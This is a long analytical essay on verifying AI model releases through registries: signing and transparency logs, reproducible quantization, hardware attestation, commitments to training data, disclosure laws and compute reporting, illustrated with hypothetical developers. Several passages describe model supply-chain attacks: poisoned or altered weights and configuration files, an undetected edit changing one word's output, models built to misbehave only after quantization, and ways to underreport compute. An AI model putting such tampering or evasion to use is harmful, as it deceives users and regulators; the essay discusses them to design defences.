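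Some information may never be fit to publish, such as details of a weakness that attackers could use. New York exempts reports of serious incidents from its public records law. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then notice a contradiction, but publishers, customers and rivals, who may know things the officials don't, still wouldn't see the reports. Developers should therefore have to justify secrecy field by field. For example, they have no reason to withhold the hashes of a model that anyone can download, because those hashes reveal nothing.

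The last objection is that bad actors won't register. Anyone can copy an open model, alter it and pass it on, and a foreign developer may ignore both New York and Washington. Developers can also try to stay just below the thresholds. Registration at release misses models that a company uses only internally. New York partly covers these, because companies must file even if they only develop a frontier model in the state, and large developers must regularly send the office summaries of the risks from internal use. S. 5061's registry would not cover them, because providers would not have to register a model until they put it on the market.

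Registration rules can reach foreign developers that want customers. The EU's duties apply to providers outside Europe that sell there, and most of them have to appoint a representative inside the EU. China's measures let its regulator have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. A check in loading software or a cloud catalogue doesn't depend on the developer's nationality, just as Chrome treats a Croatian CA and an American one alike. None of these measures reaches a person who downloads an unregistered model and runs it on their own computer. No registry could change that unless the state inspected private machines, which none of these laws or bills proposes.

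## What can a log of model releases establish?

Suppose a contract required Tarnfield to register Tarn-4, and a customer wants to check the 48 downloaded files against the release entry. Publishers already have tools for making such entries. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, issued a standard for signing models, and the signing service Sigstore runs Rekor, a public transparency log of signatures.

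### Signing a model, step by step

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature file that covers all of a model's parts. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes through the procedure with a real model. If Tarnfield used Sigstore, the release of Tarn-4 would go like this:

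1. *Hash every file.* Tarnfield's software hashes each of the 48 files, splitting very large ones into pieces to save time. Anyone who alters a file later, on the hosting site or on its way to the customer, changes its hash.
2. *Build the manifest.* The software lists each file's path beside its hash. If Tarnfield signed each file separately, an attacker could combine Tarn-4's weights with a genuine but outdated configuration file from an earlier model. One list for the whole model prevents this and also exposes deletions. When Red Hat signed a copy of an IBM model and then removed one configuration file, verification failed.
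3. *Obtain a certificate.* A Tarnfield employee, or the automated system that builds the release, logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub. Sigstore's own CA, Fulcio, then certifies that a newly generated public key belongs to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, so a thief who breaks in a month later finds no usable signing key.
4. *Sign the manifest.* The software signs the list and puts the list, signature and certificate in one file. An attacker who replaces both the model and its manifest now has to sign under a different identity.
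5. *Record the signature in Rekor.* The log returns an inclusion proof, which goes into the signature file. The recorded time shows that Tarnfield signed while the certificate was valid, so customers can still check the signature after the certificate expires. A rogue employee or someone who hijacks the release account can still sign a model, but Tarnfield can find the signature in the log.
6. *Verify.* The customer tells the software which identity and provider to expect. The software hashes the files again and checks them against the manifest. It also checks the signature, the certificate and the proof from Rekor, and rejects the model if anything fails.

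Publishers can skip the log because the standard also accepts ordinary certificates and bare keys. Red Hat notes that the signature file then holds only the key or the certificate chain. Such a signature still protects against tampering on the way to the customer, but someone who steals the key can sign a false model for one victim, and the publisher may never learn of it.

Unless a log has witnesses, or readers who compare checkpoints, its operator can show different lists to different users. Google therefore claims too much when it recommends Sigstore partly on the grounds that the public log rules out such split views, so that every user gets exactly the same model. A log of signatures also doesn't stop Tarnfield from signing two different sets of files as Tarn-4, so a registry has to add a rule that each model name has one current entry.

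### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Customers check them against NVIDIA's own certificate rather than a Sigstore identity, so they don't look for a log entry. According to *Model Signature Verification*, the customer has to find a version tag in a settings file, download the model, signature and certificate separately, and run the verification command. NVIDIA's software automatically compares checksums (plain hashes) of the downloaded files, but it leaves checking the signature to the customer. The certificate comes from the catalogue's own server, so an intruder there could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and only a customer who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

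Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tried to remove the effort of signing. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload a model as usual and Kaggle signs it under their account's identity, records the signature in Sigstore's log and displays the result. Anyone who hijacks the account will also get a valid signature, but the author can discover this from the log. IBM signs models in its Granite family with Sigstore and calls the feature experimental.

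Signing was rare on Hugging Face in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared the site with three registries that distribute software.

| Site | Policy on signing | Share signed in 2023 | Valid signatures among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Compulsory | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
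| PyPI (Python packages) | Discouraged, then abolished in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, people had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million *commits* (saved changes to a model's files), and 296 of those signatures were valid. Researchers could not find out why the others failed because the site did not publish its users' public keys. A valid signature covers only one commit, and the commits before and after it may be unsigned.

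Schorlemmer and colleagues found that requiring signatures increased their number and that a dedicated tool improved their quality. Neither news of major attacks nor new government guidance had a measurable effect. CAs likewise logged their certificates when browsers required it, not because of the DigiNotar breach.

Signing is much more common in ordinary programming. According to *Claimed or Attested?* (2026), 17.59% of 5.87 billion software commits carry a signature, but 99% of the signatures come from PGP, an older system in which people manage their own keys. Certificates of the kind Sigstore issues account for 0.02%. Hugging Face has improved how publishers prove their identity when they upload. According to its *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), automated systems have been able to publish there under their own identity, without a stored password, since June 2026. This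 makes accounts harder to steal but gives people who download a model nothing to verify.

### What a valid signature leaves open

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) makes the general argument for signing models. People who could never train a powerful model themselves can now download one, but in doing so they take on risks that attackers have already begun to exploit. Someone may have replaced the model with malware, or the publisher may have trained it with vulnerable software or on poisoned or restricted data. The paper proposes that publishers use Sigstore to sign their models and to prove properties of the datasets they use.

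A signature protects well against replacement but much less against the other two risks, because if an attacker gets in before the signing, the compromised model will carry the publisher's own signature. Google's case for signing assumes that nobody has compromised the training systems. Yet *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. The same problem has occurred with ordinary software. In 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds received malware with the company's valid signature.

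*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The coalition recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication. If Tarnfield did this, differing hashes would reveal a change made between the two signatures, but not tampering during training.

Customers also have to know which identity to expect. An impostor can open an account under the name "Tarnfield Labs", sign a harmful model and pass every check that relies on that account. The software needs the exact identity and the name of the provider that vouched for it. This can be fragile. IBM's page, for example, gives the address for its Granite models once in lower case and once with capitals. CoSAI leaves customers to decide whom to trust. A registry could do more by publishing the identities that may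 sign each developer's releases. It would then have to check who controls a name, as CAs do for websites, and would face disputes over who made a model.

The manifest can also leave files out. The signing program skips some housekeeping files by default, according to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, and IBM tells users to ignore two such paths. These omissions are probably harmless, but signing only the weights leaves much more exposed. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed what fifteen deployed models returned to users by altering only the surrounding scripts and configuration files. A registry should therefore require a manifest of everything the model needs to run, and loading software should refuse files that are not on it.

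Files can also change after they are checked at download. Kliukovkin points out that the check proposed for the model-serving system KServe runs only once, at start-up, and that another program with access to the same storage could change the files afterwards. Gan and Ghodsi propose repeating the check every time the model loads. Hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters, small by current standards, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their program hashes the model on the graphics processor as it loads, and was up to 269 times faster than the ordinary method.

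### Why people often run files the developer never signed

A customer who wants to run Tarn-4 on a laptop probably won't use Tarnfield's 48 files, because the full model is too large. Volunteers and companies publish *quantized* versions, which store each number in fewer bits (about 4 instead of 16, for example). The hashes of these smaller files don't match any in Tarnfield's entry. Whoever made a quantized version can sign it, but the signature doesn't show that they started from Tarn-4 or that they changed nothing else.

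Software developers can check this kind of conversion by repeating it. The makers of Debian, a free operating system, build their packages twice under deliberately different conditions, and more than 96% come out identical to the last byte. An outsider can therefore build a Debian program from its published source code and check whether it matches the distributed version. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether outsiders could do the same with quantized models.

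They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Two contained no model weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each repository they chose one typical file and looked for the four things needed to make it again:

- the original weights;
- the version of the conversion software;
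- any calibration data, which records how much each weight matters;
- the *build environment*, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings that turned the conversion software's source code into a working program.

None of the 198 repositories recorded the build environment, and the format has no field for it. The original weights and the calibration data were available for 148 repositories, and in 111 of these the repository itself supplied the weights. Nineteen *model cards* (the publishers' descriptions) gave the version of llama.cpp. Sixty mentioned particular kinds of hardware, but only for running the model.

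Compiler settings matter because they affect rounding. The common 4-bit formats divide the weights into small blocks and store each weight as a 4-bit code, with a scale for each block. The software tries different scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. The search repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Some compilers combine the two operations and round once, while others round after each.

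Suppose a computer keeps only two digits and computes 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.02. If it rounds after the multiplication, 1.44 becomes 1.4, and adding 0.02 gives 1.42, which rounds to 1.4. If it rounds only at the end, 1.46 becomes 1.5. Real computers keep many more digits, but when the search compares two scales that are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can change which one it picks.

Liu and Tsai converted one model into four formats on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and on a Linux machine with an x86 processor, the type that Intel and AMD make. With default settings, three of the four results differed between the machines, but all four matched when the combined operation was switched off. In their test, switching it off made almost no difference to how well the model predicted text. A proposal to make this change in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

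They then tried to recreate eight published files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories by the same publisher, who had also released the original weights and the calibration data. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they could reproduce one, an 8-bit file. They were missing the compiler setting and the publisher's recipe, which was needed because a "4-bit" file mixes several precisions. In the newer models the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision without mentioning it on the card, although anyone can read these choices from the finished file. With the compiler setting and the recipe supplied, seven of the eight files came out identical on x86 and five on Arm.

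| Model | 4-bit file, x86 | 4-bit file, Arm | 8-bit file, x86 | 8-bit file, Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Identical | Identical | Identical | One part differs |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Identical | Identical | Identical | One part differs |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Identical | Identical | Identical | Identical |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No match | No match | Identical | Identical |

The two partial failures on Arm are trivial, because the two processors store different codes for the same value when a block contains only zeros. The other failure is more serious. The older version of llama.cpp behind that file adapts itself to the processor it is compiled on, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried produced a match. They also tried to recalculate one model's calibration data from the text the publisher had linked to. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the recalculated data changed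 141 of the 335 parts of the finished model. Reproducing a model exactly therefore requires the original calibration file, and a record of how the publisher made it is not enough.

The figure of 0 out of 198 measures only what publishers write down. Someone willing to guess the environment can recreate at least three of the files. The trial was small and relied mostly on one publisher and one family of models, though the 4-bit version of an IBM model behaved the same way. Liu and Tsai did not test formats that other software makes on graphics processors, where exact repetition may be harder.

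Unrecorded settings also let a dishonest publisher hide changes, which only an exact match can rule out. If a checker has to allow for all the build environments that the study compared, about two million small, scattered edits to a model with 1.1 billion 4-bit weights would not stand out from ordinary variation. An attacker who chooses the edits carefully needs far fewer. Liu and Tsai changed only the numbers that represent a single word and made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

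They propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of everything that went into it, including the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file and the build environment. Independent volunteers would repeat the conversion and publish in a transparency log whether their result matched. A registry could adopt this for derived models. A volunteer's entry would point to Tarnfield's entry 3, and anyone with a suitable computer could repeat the conversion and dispute the volunteer's finding. Debian's developers have an easier task, because many of the differences between their builds are dates and file paths that they can strip out. Differences between quantized models are in the weights, so publishers have to fix the settings or record them.

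An exact match does not show whether the original model is safe. Researchers have shown that a developer can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after honest quantization. Every volunteer checking such a model would report a match.

### Models that stay on the developer's servers

None of these checks helps customers of Ostrel Large, because the model runs on Ostrel's own servers and customers have no files to hash. Entry 5 in the registry lists the hashes of 64 files, but nothing connects a particular answer to those files. Ostrel could switch to a cheaper quantized version when demand is high, or give government testers one model and customers another. If Ostrel signed its answers, customers would know that the answers came from Ostrel, but not which model produced them.

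*Hardware attestation* offers a partial solution. Manufacturers install a signing key in some processors and certify the matching public key. These processors can also run software in a protected area that the server's operator cannot read, and they hash the software as it loads. When a customer's device connects, the processor signs a statement containing these hashes, known as *measurements*, and a public key for encrypting messages to the protected area. The device can then encrypt its question so that only the measured software can read it.

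The customer still has to know which measurements to accept, and a transparency log can provide the list. If devices accept only software whose measurements are in the log, an operator has to log any special version it runs for one customer, and researchers may notice it there. Browsers apply the same rule when they reject unlogged certificates.

Apple has used this arrangement since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple enters the measurements of its server software in a public log and releases the software itself for outside researchers to inspect. A phone will encrypt a request only for servers whose attested software is in the log. Apple wants to show that the servers run software that does not keep users' data. Because Apple makes the phones, the servers and their processors, it could introduce the check without persuading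 anyone else, but users also depend on Apple at every stage.

For attestation to show which model had answered, Ostrel would have to run software that hashes the weights and includes the result in the signed statement. Measuring the serving software alone would not identify the weights if that software loads whatever it finds in storage. The statement should also cover the hidden instructions and filters around the model, which can change its answers as much as the weights do. A customer's device could then compare the hashes with entry 5, and government testers could confirm that customers were using the version they had examined, without Ostrel revealing its weights. Kliukovkin reports that KServe can already decrypt a model inside a protected area, but that feature controls who can read the weights and does not show customers which model they are using.

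A measurement also identifies a program without showing that it is safe. Somebody has to study the software, and outsiders have to work from the finished program unless they can rebuild it exactly from its source code. Attestation doesn't show how Ostrel trained the model or whether the model will behave well, either.

The signed statement is also only as reliable as the key inside the processor, because anyone who extracts that key can sign false measurements. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted such keys from server processors by intercepting their memory traffic with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to a server. Most criminals lack that access, but Ostrel has it, and Ostrel is the company that customers would be using attestation to check.

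## Can a log make statements about training data trustworthy?

The hashes in a release entry show which files Tarnfield published as Tarn-4, but not what text it trained the model on. For that, readers have only Tarnfield's declaration that it used 18 trillion tokens of text and code, with no books from the Marlowe Press catalogue. Whether anyone could catch a lie in that declaration depends on exactly what Tarnfield claims.

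### Four claims and who can check them

| Claim | Who knows whether it is true |
|---|---|
| Tarnfield used the Harrow Archive, a collection of web pages | Tarnfield. The archive's owner may know that Tarnfield downloaded a copy, but not what it did with it. |
| Tarnfield used nothing except nine listed datasets | Tarnfield, if it kept records of every training run, including those behind any older model it built on |
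| Tarnfield did not use Marlowe Press's books | Tarnfield, if it searched thoroughly. Its web data may contain copies that nobody has noticed. |
| Tarnfield obtained its data lawfully | Nobody alone. Tarnfield knows where it got a book, Marlowe Press knows whether it sold a licence, and a court decides whether copyright law required one. |

Marlowe Press knows its own catalogue and licences, but it couldn't see Tarnfield assemble the data. Unlike a domain owner, it therefore has no records of its own to compare with the entry. If the declaration mentions only "books and web pages", Marlowe Press doesn't even have a name to search for.

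A model's output is sometimes evidence of what it was trained on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey of what cryptography and AI can do for each other, cites a large literature on extracting training text from models and on testing whether a given text was in a model's training data. If Tarn-4 reproduces three pages of a Marlowe novel, Tarnfield will struggle to defend its denial. A single paragraph is weaker evidence, because it may come from a review that quoted the book. If Tarn-4 reproduces nothing, Marlowe Press has learned very little and can't confirm the denial, because a model can train on a book without being able to repeat it.

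### Committing to data without publishing it

If Tarnfield doesn't want rivals to read its declaration, it can log a *commitment* instead. This is a hash of the declaration together with a *salt*, a secret random value that stops outsiders from guessing the contents. If a court asks in 2028, Tarnfield hands over the declaration and the salt, and the court recomputes the hash and checks it against the log.

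Tarnfield could still cheat by logging two commitments in March 2026, one to "We used the books" and one to "We did not", and later revealing whichever suited it. The rule that each model name has one current entry should therefore cover commitments too.

Tarnfield can commit to the data in the same way. Suppose one of its datasets holds ten million documents. Tarnfield hashes each document with its own salt, builds a Merkle tree over the hashes and logs the root hash. To show later that a document is in the dataset, it reveals the document, its salt and an inclusion proof. The proof has 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, because ten million is between 2²³ and 2²⁴. The other documents stay secret. At 1,000 tokens per document, all of Tarn-4's data would be 18 billion documents, and a proof would have 35 hashes.

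A sorted tree can show that a document is missing, which an ordinary tree can't, so Tarnfield arranges the document hashes in numerical order. If the hash of a Marlowe novel begins 7c41a6f2, Tarnfield shows that position 4,853,112 holds a hash beginning 7c41a5d0 and that position 4,853,113 holds one beginning 7c41a70b. The novel's hash would have to lie between these two, but their positions are adjacent, so the novel isn't in the tree. The two inclusion proofs total 1,536 bytes.

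This works only if the whole tree is sorted. Otherwise, Tarnfield could hide the novel at the far end, and the two neighbours would look just as convincing. Somebody has to read all ten million hashes once to check the order. Alternatively, the registry could require a *sparse Merkle tree*, in which a document's hash determines its position, so a document in the wrong place doesn't count as part of the set.

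Salts also prevent Marlowe Press from working out where its novel belongs, because the position depends on a secret. Tarnfield can solve this with a *verifiable random function*, a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but whose result the holder can prove correct to others. Marlowe Press would submit its novel, and Tarnfield would return the position, evidence that the position is right, and the proof of absence.

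### What the commitment leaves out

Nothing so far ensures that the tree contains exactly the documents used in training. Tarnfield could commit to ten million harmless documents and then train on those and on the Marlowe catalogue, and every proof of absence would still succeed. It could also include documents it never used, perhaps to make the data look more diverse or better licensed than it was.

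Even an honestly built tree misses near-copies. A scan with one misread letter has a different hash from the publisher's file, and so does a chapter copied onto a fan site. Tarnfield could hash every run of 50 consecutive words instead of whole documents, so that changing one word would alter at most 50 hashes. With 1,000 passages per document, the tree would have ten billion entries, and a proof would still need only 34 hashes. However, this method would miss translations and paraphrases.

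Text can also reach a model through another model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) reports that the company generated synthetic training data with GPT-5, its o-series models and the GPT-4 family. If a developer's older model learned from a novel, a newer one may learn from the older model's imitation of it, even if no document in the newer model's dataset contains a line of the book. A claim to have used no other data therefore has to cover the older models' training too.

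### Recording the training as it happens

Several research groups have tried to connect training data to the finished model with an *AI bill of materials*, a structured list of the data, code, settings and earlier models used to build it. Their approaches differ mainly in who signs the list.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes that suppliers and developers sign hashes of their own datasets, training code, settings and weights, with each record referring to the records it builds on. But the scheme would still rely on Tarnfield to state which datasets went into Tarn-4. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that they assume data providers and signers are honest, and that they haven't yet worked out how to withdraw signatures after a component turns out to be compromised.

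They also suggest signing only samples of very large datasets, since some run to petabytes. This seems a poor tradeoff, because most of the data could then be changed undetected, and the savings are very small compared with the cost of training. At one gigabyte per second, one processor core would hash a petabyte in about 12 days, and a hundred cores would do it in under three hours if the storage could keep up.

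*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) makes the operator of the training service responsible for signing. The prototype accepts a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface, trains the model itself, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the list. Users can't run their own code, because they could use it to load data that the service doesn't record. The list took about 0.4 seconds to produce whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The restrictions make the service less flexible, and it handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images in the TensorFlow software framework. It also can't recognise poisoned data that is in a valid format.

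*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) relies on hardware instead of a trusted operator. Training runs in a protected area of an Intel processor, which signs a record of the software, inputs and outputs. The record goes into a log based on Sigstore's Rekor. Each record contains the hashes of its inputs' records, so a reader can trace a model back step by step. In tests on two small language models, training took less than 8% longer.

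| System | Who signs | Special hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIBOM | Each supplier or developer, for its own part | None | No figures |
| AIBoMGen | The operator of the training service | None | About 0.4 seconds per job |
| Atlas | A processor, with a key from its protected area | Intel TDX | Under 8% more training time |

AIBoMGen and Atlas come closest to supporting a claim that Tarnfield used nothing else, because the party that records the data also watches the training. But both can miss data used in earlier training. The two Atlas tests adapted existing models, and AIBoMGen lets users supply a starting model. If that model had already learned from Marlowe's books, the new record would be accurate, but the books would still be part of the model's training history.

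Atlas also assumes that whoever runs the log is trustworthy and that nobody attacks the hardware physically. Such an attack, which intercepted memory traffic, broke the security of server processors in 2025. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that rents training from a cloud provider and worries about the provider. They are a poor fit for Marlowe Press, because Tarnfield may own the machines. Large models are also trained mostly on graphics processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues say that hardware support for attesting those remains difficult.

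Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, object that signed training records shift the problem, because an intruder who controls the training cluster, or the system that signs for it, can obtain a valid record of a poisoned run. They suggest checking as many steps as possible by repeating them. Cleaning the data and converting the finished model can be made to give the same result every time, so an outsider with access to the inputs can redo them and compare hashes. Only the training itself would then depend on a signed record.

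### Proving which data produced the weights

A *proof of training data* is evidence that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. In the simplest version, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used between copies. A checker picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training and compares the results with the saved copies.

Repeating a training run rarely gives identical weights. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that graphics processors don't always perform operations in the same order, and that the resulting small rounding differences grow over millions of steps. The checker therefore has to accept results that are close but not identical, and researchers have exploited that tolerance to forge proofs with much less computation than training requires.

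In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a check that needs less computation. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so the checker can test whether each saved copy does better on the data the developer says it has just used. This can catch a developer that lists documents it never used, but a small undeclared addition is much harder to detect. Five hundred Marlowe books at 130,000 tokens each would make up 0.0004% of Tarn-4's data. If Tarnfield used them all in one of 1,000 training intervals and a checker repeated ten intervals at random, the checker would have a 1% chance of including the right one and would still have to notice the difference.

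Cryptography could in principle close the gap. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a checker confirm, without seeing the inputs, that a computation was done correctly. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for the result of any calculation on the committed data, with a proof that it is correct. Marlowe Press could ask whether any document shares 50 consecutive words with its catalogue, and Tarnfield could answer without showing anyone the data. The proof of training would also have to show that it began from random weights rather than from an existing model.

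The obstacle is the computation these proofs require. Kaizen, a 2024 system for producing them, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with ten million parameters. Large language models have many thousands of times more parameters and train for many thousands of steps. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still described the field as one of prototypes and listed as an open question which statements about modern training anyone could feasibly prove.

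### What the law makes developers disclose

For now, rights holders mostly depend on what developers have to publish. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to release a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks them to give the size of the data within broad bands and to name the large public datasets, the programs that collected web pages, and the most relevant web domains. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them, with a lighter rule for small companies. If developers obtained private datasets from third parties without a licence from the rights holders, they need to name them only if the datasets are already publicly known. Marlowe Press would probably most like to know about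 these unlicensed datasets.

OpenAI's summary of the training data for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model went on the EU market and three days before enforcement began. The company selected the top size band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", and named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. In the field for domain names, it gave categories such as "legal and government resources" but no domain names. It chose "Other" rather than yes or no when asked whether it had signed licensing agreements with rights holders.

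The summary does contain one detail a publisher can use. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and publishes its IP addresses, so Marlowe Press could search its own server records for visits. A visit would show that OpenAI fetched a page, but not that it used the page for training. The search would also miss copies on other people's sites.

Many developers have filed late or not at all. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, reports a count made five days after enforcement began on 2 August. The lab's page *GPAI Training Transparency* gives a later count of 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The lab criticises many of the summaries as vague or incomplete and reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance, with fines possible. Maynard, who compiles the filings into a dataset, found that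 Google had answered only three of the six questions about sources.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites, covering 12 topics that include sources, copyright status and dates of collection. PYMNTS points out that the law doesn't define how much detail is enough. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It mentions "trillions of tokens" and data that "may be protected by copyright", but names no dataset.

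The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general statute against unfair competition, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI has sued, arguing that the law compels it to speak and to give away trade secrets. The state replies that it asks only for factual, high-level descriptions of a product. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

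Neither law gives Marlowe Press a list of works. A Californian bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Joe Mullin argues in Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that developers can't comply, because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to compare with their data and much of the internet carries no reliable copyright information. This is a serious objection to asking every developer for a complete list, but a much weaker one to requiring developers to search for works that a publisher submits, since the publisher would supply the text and evidence of its rights. OpenAI opposes even telling copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

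Maynard notes in *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* that no single registry holds the EU summaries, because each developer publishes its own. A developer can therefore replace a summary without leaving a dated copy elsewhere. One saved copy of OpenAI's California filing reads "Updated: 17 days ago" but doesn't show what had changed. Logging a hash of each version and archiving the texts would require almost no resources and would settle later arguments about what a developer had disclosed and when.

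### Is a dated claim worth having without proof?

Allen and colleagues list the belief that recording a model's data on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy among the misconceptions of their field. Their objection applies equally to a transparency log. They write that a record of provenance is not a proof of provenance. Even perfect knowledge of the data would not tell anyone how the model will behave, because the training procedure matters too. They add that randomness in training makes it infeasible, even in principle, to check most models' weights against the recorded process. This describes ordinary practice well but is slightly overstated, since engineers can fix the order of operations and the rounding, though doing so slows training.

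The point about provenance is correct, and it is the one that matters for Marlowe Press. But the log changes what Tarnfield has to do to get away with a false declaration.

Suppose Marlowe Press sues in 2028 and the court orders Tarnfield to produce its training data. Without a commitment, Tarnfield could remove the books and hand over the rest. If it had logged the dataset's top hash in March 2026, the court's expert could recompute the hash and see that the altered dataset did not match. To deceive the court, Tarnfield would have had to prepare the false dataset two years earlier, before it knew who would sue or what they would ask for, and keep it consistent with its storage bills, purchase records, emails and the memories of its staff. A company could still do this if it planned carefully, but not if it started lying only after it was sued.

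A sealed copy held by a notary would serve the court equally well, but the log also lets publishers, customers and foreign regulators see that Tarnfield has made exactly one commitment.

The commitment is useless if Tarnfield no longer has the data. Privacy law may force it to erase some documents, and salts help because once Tarnfield destroys a document and its salt, the remaining hash reveals nothing. But Tarnfield could also destroy Marlowe's books this way and claim it was answering a privacy request. It should therefore have to log each deletion with a reason and suspend deletion of any material that a publisher has formally disputed.

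An auditor inside the company could test the declaration without waiting for a lawsuit. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These organisations study AI safety, so a publisher can't count on them to look for its books in training data, but an auditor of training data could work on similar terms.

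Such an auditor at Tarnfield could recompute the top hash from the stored files and compare the list of files with those the training jobs opened. The auditor could also search the text for near-copies of Marlowe's catalogue, which hashes of whole documents cannot detect, and report the result without revealing the data. Visits during training would be more useful than a visit afterwards, because Tarnfield would find it harder to hide an extra dataset while the machines were reading it. An auditor who arrives later sees only what Tarnfield has kept, but can use the commitment to check whether it is the data Tarnfield vouched for at release.

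## Can a registry keep track of compute?

Tarnfield's compute report states that training Tarn-4 took 3 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Marlowe Press had no records to compare with Tarnfield's account of its training data, but other people know about computing on this scale because they made and sold the chips, built the data centre and supplied the electricity. A registry could list chips and their owners, data centres, or the training runs themselves, and officials could compare the entries with what these suppliers know.

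### From chips to operations

Suppose Tarnfield trained Tarn-4 on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 16-bit precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so assume that they averaged 35% of their top speed, a share that engineers call *utilisation*. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is

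100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶

Outsiders are least likely to know the utilisation, and a small error in it can decide whether a report passes. The unrounded total is 2.72 × 10²⁶, which makes Tarnfield's reported figure 10.2% too high. That figure would narrowly fail the 10% tolerance that McKernon and colleagues propose for their registry, but it would pass if the assessor put utilisation at 36%.

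Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The frontier AI laws of California and New York apply above 10²⁶. Tarn-4's training far exceeded both thresholds, but Tarnfield could try to appear below them by underreporting the compute it used.

| What Tarnfield reports | Operations | Below 10²⁶? | Below 10²⁵? |
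|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | No | No |
| Three unrelated runs of 30 days | 9.1 × 10²⁵ each | Yes | No |
| 28 unrelated runs of about three days | 9.7 × 10²⁴ each | Yes | Yes |
| Only 36,000 chips worked on Tarn-4 | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Utilisation of 12% | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Utilisation of 1.2% | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |

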